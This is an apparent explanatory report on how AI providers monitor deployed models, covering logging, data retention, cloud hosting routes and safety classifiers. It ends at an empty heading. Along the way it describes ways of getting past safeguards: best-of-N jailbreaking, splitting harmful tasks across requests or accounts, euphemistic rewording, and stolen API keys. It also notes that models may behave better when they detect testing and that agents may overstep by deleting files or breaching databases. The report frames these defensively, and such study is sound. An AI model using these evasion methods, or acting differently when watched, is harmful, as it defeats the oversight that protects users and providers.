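# How providers of general-purpose AI models monitor use after release: logs, privacy limits and reports from deployers

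## Who runs a general-purpose model and what its provider can see

A general-purpose AI model is trained on large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing code, answering questions about a contract, or carrying out longer jobs with other software as its tools. The company that develops the model and makes it available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral, is its provider. Some people use a model in the provider's own app, but many use it inside another firm's product, sometimes on computers run by a third firm. Monitoring after release means any measurement of the system once it is in use, from counting errors to reading flagged conversations. A provider can measure only what passes through its own systems or what others send it.

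### What tests before release leave open

Providers test their models before release, but only under conditions the tester picks. A model can also answer the same input differently each time, so one run without problems does not rule out problems in another, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add that some models have shown they can tell when they are being tested. Such a model may behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

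The product around the model also matters, because the firm that builds it adds its own instructions and documents and often gives the model tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that nobody can predict the size of the gap from one format alone. So no standard correction can turn a score for the bare model into a score for the product.

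Good benchmark results do not settle the matter either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. (That is the number of interactions, not of unsafe answers, so no failure rate follows from it.)

Tests also miss ordinary faults. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal feedback, and it investigated only when they kept increasing. It found three separate infrastructure bugs. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic added that its privacy controls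 had kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. In 2026, neither internal tests nor use by staff caught any of three faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (InfoQ, 2026). Both cases involved the provider's own products, where it can see about as much as it ever can.

Better tests can narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers use evaluations to predict, before release, how often a model will misbehave, then compare the prediction with the rate in actual use. That comparison needs data from monitoring, so the method cannot replace monitoring. Tool use is the hardest case because testers may have to recreate files, websites and other parts of the environment that change as the model acts. Misuse is also hard to foresee because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools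 and the downstream software. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature for this reason.

### What monitoring is for, and who should do it

Someone who monitors a model in use may be looking for four different things. The first is misuse, such as writing malicious code or running a fraud. The second is misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its user or working around a restriction. The third is a malfunction, as in Anthropic's case. The fourth is an effect on society that doesn't show up in any single conversation. For example, if many employers screen applicants with the same model, the same people may lose out everywhere.

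Rao and colleagues divide the ground more finely. Their centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists and a larger one with 157 attendees. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Six categories came out of this:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operation: is the service steady across its infrastructure?
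- human factors: how do people and the system interact?
- security: is the system safe against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it meet laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: what does it do to people's lives more widely?

Misuse falls under security here, as does, somewhat oddly, a model that deceives the people monitoring it. Faults are split between functionality and operation. Human factors came up relatively more in the workshops than in the papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the human side. The evidence is good for showing what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong. The literature review stops at June 2025, so it doesn't cover the models and contract terms of 2026.

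The report leaves open two questions from participants that matter most to a provider: "Who should do monitoring?" and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The answers may differ, since a clinic may be the first to notice a harmful answer but be unable to change the model, while the provider, which can change it, may never hear of the clinic. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, for the point that developers know how others use their model only if a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its customer, and passes the information on. Some in the software industry conclude that providers should only receive and act on such reports, and not monitor use themselves.

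### The parties

The provider develops the model. A downstream provider builds a product on another company's model and sells that product. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its users, and the end user is the person who types the question. The host runs the model on its computers and may be the provider, a cloud company or the customer. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds affected people, who may never use the product, such as a job applicant who meets discrimination because a recruiter relied on an AI tool. EU data protection law instead distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

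One company may develop a model, host it and run the app people use, or different companies may do these things. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, which *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives as the simple case. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it on its Azure servers and offers software developers an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model. Language learners use OpenAI's GPT-4 through the Duolingo Max app. Duolingo receives its users' data, and so does the host, which must process the data for the model to answer. Learners and Duolingo may still expect the host to treat the data as private.

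### Routes from the provider to the user

What a provider can see depends mostly on who hosts the model and how many companies stand between the provider and the end user. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts can change any entry.

| Route | Content of prompts and answers | Customer's identity | End user's identity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Visible, within the provider's privacy rules | The account holder | The account holder, as registered | Only what users write, rate or report |
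| Provider's API, for the customer's own work | Visible during processing; later only if the provider keeps it | The organisation with the account | Unknown unless the customer sends an identifier | Only what the customer reports |
| Software built on the API | As above, including text that the software adds | The software firm; its business customers only if it registers them | At most what the firm passes on, often a coded identifier | Only what travels back through the firm |
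| Third-party cloud that runs the model | None by default; some terms have required sharing | The cloud company holds the account; the provider may learn of some customers | Normally unknown | Only what the cloud company or customer reports |
| Third-party cloud that sells the model while the provider runs it | Much as on the API | Identifiers and billing data | Unknown unless the customer sends an identifier | Only what the customer reports |
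| Customer's own machines | None unless the customer sends it | The licence holder | Unknown | Only what the customer reports |
| Downloadable weights | None | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Public incidents and indirect signs |

The last column contains little for any route, including the provider's own app. A provider can read an answer about a drug dose but cannot see whether anyone took the drug. The content column reflects that whoever runs the model must process every prompt, but this does not mean that anyone keeps or reads it. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions.

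A provider knows which organisation pays for API access, but it can distinguish the people behind the requests only if that organisation chooses to label them. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that organisations attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, which the organisation makes by hashing an email address or internal user ID (scrambling it in a way that is hard to reverse). The code lets OpenAI block one person rather than the whole organisation. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI sends a warning, and if such requests continue, usually past seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to that model.

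Anthropic's *User Profiles* let a platform register each of its end customers, with details such as country, account status and a hashed email address. When the platform resells access to a company, the profile can also include that company's real-world name, but only if the platform supplies it. Anthropic does not verify the details, so the system depends on the platform being honest and careful.

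Each additional intermediary can make it harder for a provider to see who is using its model. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, forwards a hashed user identity when a provider requires one, never the raw value. If a customer sends no identifier, all its users share a single identity upstream, and one person's violation can affect the whole account. OpenRouter documents this, but some resellers disclose much less. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers. Only one of the 17 held a valid corporate registration, and most did not disclose which models they used. Such a reseller probably looks to the provider like any other account, even though many people unknown to the provider are using it.

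When a cloud company sells access to a model, whether the model's provider can see how customers use it depends on who runs the service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the provider delivers its model and AWS copies the software into an account that AWS alone operates. The provider has no access to that account, to its logs (the stored records of requests) or to customers' prompts and answers. Microsoft applies similar terms to its "Azure Direct Models", which include OpenAI's. Microsoft hosts them and monitors for abuse, and OpenAI does not get the prompts or answers. Microsoft Foundry, which sells these models, also sells Claude, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service even where it runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic reviews the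 content that its safety systems flag, and it stores usage data, identifiers and the scores of its safety classifiers (programs that rate prompts or answers for signs of prohibited use) on its own systems. A business that buys both OpenAI's models and Claude through Foundry might not realise that two different companies are monitoring its use for abuse.

These terms also change. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers that they had to opt into sharing their data with Anthropic, because Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review. By November, under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS did the review itself and shared no content with Anthropic. Google Cloud's August terms required customers to enable sharing with Anthropic for the same model. How much Anthropic could see of Fable 5 in use thus depended on the cloud and the month. Terms on sharing aggregate metrics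 vary too. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to compile anonymised classifier metrics and share them with providers. The October version on AWS's European site does not include this permission.

When the model runs inside the customer's own set-up, the provider normally sees only what the customer sends it. Poolside, a model developer, describes a halfway case in which its model runs in Bedrock, a private link connects it to the customer's network, and neither prompts nor answers enter Bedrock's logs. Poolside lists this as a selling point, which suggests that many customers don't want their provider to see how they use the model.

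Providers can see least when people can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after download there is no central point from which to observe use, and no way to take the model back. Developers can still look at modified versions that others host in public, or infer likely misuse from abuse of comparable models behind an API. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes watermarks that developers can put in the weights and methods for working out whether one model descends from another, but warns that such tracking raises privacy concerns. These tools help to establish which model played a part in a harm that somebody has already noticed, but do little to reveal harms nobody has noticed yet.

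Stein and colleagues point out that when a firm runs a downloaded model on rented servers, a host still receives and processes the usage data. There are fewer such records when individuals run the model on their own hardware. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore suggests looking to distribution channels, which may be better placed than developers to track what open models do.

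### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort what there is to know into three kinds, and each tends to sit with a different party.

Information about model integration and use covers which firms and sectors build on a model and how heavily they use it. Hosts usually have this information. A host could, for example, count requests by industry or region to find out whether hospitals or courts have come to rely on one model. Information about application use covers what people use the finished product for, such as therapy or screening CVs, and what the product can do, such as browse the web. The firm that makes the application usually has this information. Information about incidents and impacts covers harms, near misses and slower changes such as lost jobs. It comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics, and often no company in the supply chain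 has it.

Stein and colleagues argue that the three kinds of records are far more useful together. A rise in complaints about unfair hiring proves little about AI, but if usage data also show that many recruiters screen CVs with the same few systems, an investigator can test whether those systems contribute to the problem. Combining the records requires companies to share them, and companies have reasons to refuse. Users expect privacy, and figures on usage by sector could show rivals where to sell. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to take a leading role and to require reporting where companies won't share voluntarily. They cite medicines and transport in support, where the record is encouraging but mixed. By their own account, accident investigation boards have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries.

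Developers disclose little about the downstream impact of their models. The California report cites the 2024 Transparency Index, in which developers scored 15% on average in this area, their lowest result. The index measures what companies publish, so some may know more than the score suggests.

### One assistant, 400 businesses and a clinic

In a hypothetical case, a software firm builds a document assistant on a provider's API and sells it to 400 businesses. The assistant summarises files, answers questions about them and drafts replies. One customer is a clinic, where staff use it on referral letters. The provider develops and hosts the model, the firm is the downstream provider, the clinic is a deployer, and its doctors and receptionists are end users. The patients are affected people and have no account with any of these parties.

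One morning a doctor asks for a summary of a long letter, and the summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy.

The provider receives the request on the firm's account, with the firm's standing instructions and whatever text the assistant sent. If the provider keeps that text, anyone who reads it can tell that it is medical. But unless the firm registers its customers or sends identifiers, the provider can't tell which of the 400 customers the request came from, because all their requests arrive on the same account.

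The firm knows the names of all 400 and which features each one uses. It also knows how its software prepares a file, which may be the cause of the mistake. Suppose the assistant cuts long letters into pieces and sends the model only those that look relevant. If the assistant never sent the piece that mentions the allergy, the provider's record would contain an accurate summary of an incomplete letter, and the provider could not detect the mistake from that record.

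The patient may know only about the rash. The clinic has the full letter and is in contact with the patient, and it may eventually learn what happened. But it cannot tell whether the other 399 businesses have had the same problem, or whether the provider changed the model last week.

Misuse reverses this order. If an employee at another of the 400 businesses keeps asking the assistant for help with a dangerous pathogen, the provider's classifiers may well catch it first. The clinic has no way to know, and the firm may not be checking. But if the firm sends no identifiers, the provider cannot single out the employee. Under rules like OpenAI's, the provider warns the firm and then cuts off its access, so the clinic and all the firm's other customers lose the assistant.

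## What providers log and how long they keep it

When the clinic's doctor asks for a summary, the document assistant sends a request to the provider's API, and the provider can record much more about that request than the text of the letter. Engineers call these records and measurements of a running system telemetry. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, by asimovaddendum, divides telemetry into logs, traces and metrics. A log may record that a request timed out, or that a content filter triggered, along with the category of violation and the action that followed. Traces link the steps of one request, so an engineer can see, for instance, how the system split a question into two web searches and merged the results. Metrics are figures computed over many requests, such as the average delay or the cost per request.

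For the clinic's request, a provider could record the following:

| Item | What it would show here | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Account and API key (the secret code that admits a customer's software) | The software firm, not the clinic | Metadata |
| Time and delay | A weekday morning, a few seconds | Metadata |
| Size | A long text in, a short one out | Metadata |
| Model and settings | Which version of the model answered | Metadata |
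| Tool calls | That the model searched a file, and perhaps what it searched for | Metadata or content |
| User identifier | A code for the doctor, if the firm sends one | Metadata |
| Classifier result | A low score for every kind of misuse | Metadata derived from content |
| Full text | The firm's instructions, the parts of the letter it sent, the question and the summary | Content |

Metadata are data about a request, not including its wording. They can reveal a lot about a business, such as when its staff work, how fast its product is growing, and whether it has just begun to use the model for something new. A provider would need the full text to find the missing allergy, and even that might not show it.

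Metadata and content can overlap. OpenAI puts account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests into a class called "system data", which it defines as containing no customer content. The class also includes structured output schemas, the templates that customers send when they want an answer in fixed fields. If a developer named a field after a patient, the patient's name would be classed as system data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells customers in health care to keep patient information out of their schemas, because Anthropic caches schemas separately and without the protection that prompts get.

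Classifier results are another borderline case. OpenAI describes them as metadata derived from customer content, but a stored score that marks a prompt as probable weapons research still reveals a good deal about the prompt after the text is deleted. The distinction between content and metadata has practical effects. For example, customers can choose the region where OpenAI stores their content, but OpenAI may process and store system data elsewhere.

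Customers have to learn all this from the provider's documentation, since the model isn't a reliable source. *OpenAI's Telemetry* compares usage figures that ChatGPT produced for the author's own account with an export of the same account. ChatGPT reported activity on 24 days, but the export showed 29, and most of the other figures didn't match either. The model had probably made up at least some of them.

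### Abuse logs and stored features

Providers store prompts and answers to look for abuse and to support features that need stored data, such as continuing yesterday's conversation or searching a file. OpenAI calls the first kind of record an abuse monitoring log and the second "application state". A customer who switches off one kind of storage may still have the other.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it, as when a court orders a company to preserve records, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The period for application state depends on the feature:

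| OpenAI feature | Abuse monitoring log | Stored for the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chat completions (single exchanges) | 30 days | Nothing, with short exceptions |
| Responses, on the default setting | 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Conversations | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it |
| Uploaded files | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it or it expires |
| Speech transcription | None | None |

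The exceptions for chat completions include audio answers, which OpenAI stores for an hour so that a spoken conversation can go on.

Anthropic's retention periods also vary by feature. It keeps batches (large sets of requests that a customer submits together) for 29 days, data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them.

Anthropic's documentation is less clear about whether it keeps ordinary requests by default. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. But the same page tells customers who want those models to select a setting called "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", and Anthropic treats organisations without a special arrangement as already having retention. A business that needs certainty would need to check the setting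 on its own account.

These periods matter when someone discovers a harm late. Suppose the clinic finds out after six weeks that the summary left out the allergy. If the software firm used OpenAI's chat completions, OpenAI would normally have deleted the text after 30 days. If the firm used stored conversations, the text may still exist, though the firm could read it more easily than OpenAI could. Providers set the 30-day period with abuse in mind, and a medical error can take much longer to discover.

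### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Many businesses want the provider to keep nothing. OpenAI offers customers two arrangements, each subject to its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the customer's content from abuse monitoring logs but leaves all features available, including those that store data. Zero data retention removes the same content and also overrides the storage setting on the two main interfaces, so a developer can't turn storage on by mistake. Under both, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. This exchange is sensible in principle, but a firm with 400 business customers may not be able to ensure that all their users comply.

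Neither arrangement removes all data. OpenAI's promise covers customer content but not classifier results or system data. Features that depend on storage may also still store data for a customer with zero data retention. The same can happen under Anthropic's version, because the company's systems do not reliably block ineligible features. A developer who uploads a file moves that file outside the arrangement, perhaps without noticing.

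OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whatever retention arrangement the customer has.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, model by model. Its Safety Retention clause allows this when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", provided OpenAI tells the customer in writing beforehand. OpenAI may then keep, and let staff read, content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. Zero retention still applies to the customer's other traffic. A separate clause, which does not require a severe risk, lets OpenAI move a customer to encrypted storage on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. Zero data retention at OpenAI is therefore a default that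 the company can change after giving notice.

Anthropic calls its older zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement "Legacy ZDR". In June 2026 it said it may still store data under this arrangement where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. The arrangement covers one organisation at a time, so a company that opens a second account has to ask again. It also excludes Anthropic's web console, where a developer might well paste a real patient letter to test a prompt.

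Customers who care where their data is stored may end up with less of it retained than they intended. To store content in most regions outside the United States, an OpenAI customer must first have Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention. In Europe, the two arrangements with safety storage also qualify. As a result, OpenAI probably keeps less text from European or Japanese businesses than from American ones, for reasons unrelated to how risky their use is.

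### Retention on the clouds

A business that uses a model through a cloud company is also subject to that company's retention settings. Amazon Bedrock has four retention modes. With `none`, AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage. With `default`, the model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep data for safety purposes without passing them to the provider. With `provider_data_share`, the customer lets AWS keep the data and share them with the provider. With `inherit`, AWS uses the setting from the next level up, checking the project first, then the account, then the model's default, until it finds one that isn't `inherit`.

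Each model also has a list of accepted modes. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`. Suppose the software firm had set its account to `none` and one project to `provider_data_share`. AWS would have allowed requests to Fable 5 from that project and blocked them from the rest of the account. If the project had also called Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that didn't require sharing, AWS would not have shared those requests with the provider. A firm's security team could prevent projects from enabling sharing with a rule that forbids any mode except `none`.

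Setting `store=false` in Bedrock's Responses interface only prevents the customer from retrieving the data. For some models, AWS may still keep the data for safety review. A developer could mistake this setting for zero retention, which the customer can guarantee only by choosing `none`.

For Claude on Microsoft Foundry, the retention setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a company with zero data retention has to open a second subscription to use one of Anthropic's strongest models. Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Anthropic's own retention rules apply to the first. Google is responsible for the data in the second, and what it retains stays in its cloud. The form a customer uses may therefore determine which company keeps the record of a prompt.

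### Misuse that no single request shows

A provider can still check requests under zero data retention. The older safeguards for customers with this arrangement screen each request by itself as it passes through (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). That is enough for some kinds of misuse, such as uploading a known image of child abuse, which a program can recognise by comparing the image's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of such material from hash matches on its own services and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list.

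Other misuse only becomes visible when someone looks at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that checks each prompt separately has to block all 300 to stop the attack, while one that checks them together only has to detect that one account has sent nearly the same prompt 300 times.

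An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Security staff ask each of these questions every day, but when they are asked together about the same company, they may be preparation for a break-in. Because the parts may also come from different accounts, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a provider must store data long enough to compare them across time and accounts.

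Misuse of stolen credentials is even harder to detect, because a thief with a company's API key looks to the provider like that company, with its payment record and reputation. A change in use may reveal the thief, such as requests at odd hours, new tools, or network scanning from a firm that had only ever summarised documents. To notice such a change, the provider needs a record of the company's normal use.

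Business customers' accounts are worth monitoring even if the customers themselves are the least likely criminals. A provider approves each organisation for zero data retention, and most criminals would not qualify, but a thief, a dishonest employee or a customer's own customer can act through an approved account. So can an AI agent that goes further than its user intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into a database. The approved customer is often the victim of such misuse.

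A provider can do some of this without the full text. Counting how often a classifier flags each account would expose many clumsy attempts, and the time and volume of requests may be enough to reveal a stolen key. But metadata help only where something already looked odd. In Houze's example, each of the two questions could easily get a low score, and if the provider has kept only the scores, nobody can go back and read the questions together. The case for keeping text is therefore stronger for catching patient, skilled attackers than for catching crude ones, who are probably more numerous.

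Thirty days of logs also won't cover all of an attack that is spread over three months, although providers keep content for longer if a classifier flags it.

### What the threat reports add

Providers publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and attempted biological misuse. It follows three reports from 2025, the last of which, in November, described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks with little human help. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, using AI in this way.

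The cases do look like ones that a single request would not reveal. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. In another, which Pogorelec highlights, an AI agent handed parts of an attack on roughly 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. In a third, thieves used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider with 30 days of logs could notice such a theft on the last day and still read the first request. With zero data retention, it would have only the metadata.

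Anthropic probably needed records spanning many requests to reconstruct operations like these, but that is an inference from the detail in the cases. In the espionage case, Anthropic describes at length what the group did but not which records exposed it. Anthropic made a more direct claim in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, the company wrote there that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests. This is the best evidence that retained records can reveal attacks that other checks miss, though the count is only "several" and comes from the company whose policy it supports.

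The provider selected all of these cases. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. They show that patient, many-step misuse happens, but not how common it is or how many innocent customers an investigator had to look at for each real case.

The cases also don't test the stricter retention rule that Anthropic introduced that summer for its strongest models. In all but one case, the attackers used Anthropic's weaker models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In the exception, someone illicitly copied a stronger model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the strongest models and credits their built-in safeguards.

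### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. With the release, Anthropic introduced a rule that prompts and answers for these models must be kept for 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule. By November it listed six, after Anthropic added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

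The rule affected organisations with zero data retention. It changed nothing for people with consumer accounts or organisations on standard terms, because Anthropic already kept their data. Organisations with zero data retention could still use older Claude models, but their requests to Fable 5 returned an error unless they turned on retention. They could do this for a single workspace and keep their old terms for the rest of the organisation. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, for traffic to these models, the rule overrode agreements that businesses had already negotiated, and they could not opt out.

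Anthropic gave the reasons described above: attacks spread over many requests and the theft of customers' credentials. It added that missing an attack is more serious when the model is more capable, and called its approach conservative. It also promised not to train models on the data, which many customers would have suspected first.

Anthropic says that, by default, none of its employees can read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can see them, through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. Anthropic gives flagging only as an example, so reviews may also happen without it. Each time reviewers use this route, the system records it in a log that they cannot alter or suppress. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get a record of who looked. These controls are strong if they work as Anthropic describes,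 but customers have to take most of them on trust.

The storage period is not always 30 days. *Covered Models* gives it as at least 30 days before automatic deletion, while AWS told its customers in June that it was up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps data longer during a safety investigation or when the law requires it. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, reports a two-year limit for flagged content. A false alarm could therefore keep a confidential document on file far longer than the customer expected.

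In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the retention rule to be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Objections had already begun by then. Anthropic nevertheless called retention essential for defending against attacks that span several requests. Its admission of the business risk makes the safety motive more believable, since a company is unlikely to annoy its best customers without a good reason.

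Microsoft was among the first to object, restricting its own employees' use of Fable 5 within days of the launch. *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the block applied to internal use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and that staff could still use other Claude models with zero data retention. Microsoft's concern was where its own code and prompts would end up. It sells Claude to its own customers, so it can't have thought the model unfit for business in general.

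Anthropic collected other objections from more than 100 customers, such as banks, hospitals and law firms. Anthropic says most of them accepted that retention had value for security, but they were concerned about the obligations it could create. If a provider stores a company's data, the company may have to name that provider to all its own customers and change its contracts with them. It must also satisfy its internal rules on how an outside firm stores and audits sensitive data. For the software firm with the document assistant, one change in a supplier's terms could mean notifying 400 customers and changing 400 contracts.

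Human review was a separate problem because many of these companies work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. They did not dispute that a person should check what the automated systems flag, but they wanted that person to be one of their own employees, with the necessary training and clearance.

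This summary of the objections comes from Anthropic's announcement of a replacement, so it focuses on the complaints that the replacement could fix. Some businesses may also have overstated how much the law restricted them. For health data in the United States, Anthropic tells customers that they don't need zero data retention on top of its health-privacy arrangement, which relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs and does not require immediate deletion. A hospital might still choose to refuse retention because of its own policy or to keep its patients' trust.

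In September Anthropic began letting eligible customers use the Fable models without data retention, for a limited time and only for their own internal applications, while it prepared a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away after pressure from enterprises. The headline overstates the change, because thirty days remained the default for every model on the list, including Fable 5.2 in November.

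## Safety classifiers and what their trigger rates reveal

A provider that deletes a customer's prompts can still keep the results of its safety classifiers, as OpenAI does under zero data retention. From those results it can calculate a trigger rate, the share of requests that a classifier flags over a given period. The rate contains no text from the prompts, such as patient letters or source code, but the provider can still infer a good deal about a customer's business from that customer's rate. A rate for the whole service gives the provider very little information about misuse.

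### From a request to a flag

A classifier turns a request into a number. The simplest way to build one is to give a language model the text and ask whether the content is harmful. A provider can also train a smaller model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The cheapest method is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model produces anyway. As the main model reads and writes, it computes long lists of internal values called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

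score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's are weights set during training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the activations resemble those from harmful examples.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, compares the trade-offs of three methods. Prompting a language model takes little work to set up but adds computation and delay to every request. A specially trained classifier usually needs less computation to run but takes longer to develop. Probes are fast and need little computation, though developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the main model.

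Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It combines a probe with a trained classifier:

1. The probe scores the exchange while the model is writing its answer. It averages recent scores, so one odd word doesn't set it off.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
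3. The system combines the two results, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.
4. If the combined score passes another threshold, the system flags the exchange.

On live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 550 of every 10,000 requests (5.5%) to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 5 (0.05%). Anyone comparing two providers' trigger rates would need to know whether each provider had published the share of requests sent to the classifier or the share flagged.

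The system scores the prompt and the answer together. Anthropic's previous design checked them separately, and attackers got past it. Some split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program. Others told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

The provider chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls them a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, although it expected the false alarms to frustrate users.

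### What happens after a flag

For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks the request, notifies the user and sends it to a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different response for some higher-risk uses of the model, which OpenAI released in September. If the model's activations look suspicious, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks or resumes it.

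Flags on an account also accumulate, and when the account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes ask a person to look. It may then restrict access to biology or hacking capabilities, or ban the account. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions reports to law enforcement in severe cases. It says human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than automated systems, but they are slow and have to read what the customer wrote.

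OpenAI separately monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehavior by the model itself, such as deleting files that the user never asked it to touch. The monitor runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation, though sometimes only after the damage is done. Business customers can choose to receive alerts. OpenAI says the monitor complies with zero data retention, so it can't always give a detailed explanation of why it stopped a conversation.

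A provider can also count flags on live traffic without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues got their December figures from a shadow deployment, a term that normally means this kind of setup. Blocking can affect the count, because a user whose harmless question gets blocked may rephrase it and set off the classifier again.

Customers can't always count safety flags themselves, because some safeguards are hidden. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against using it to develop frontier language models. The company later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible.

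### Published error rates and costs

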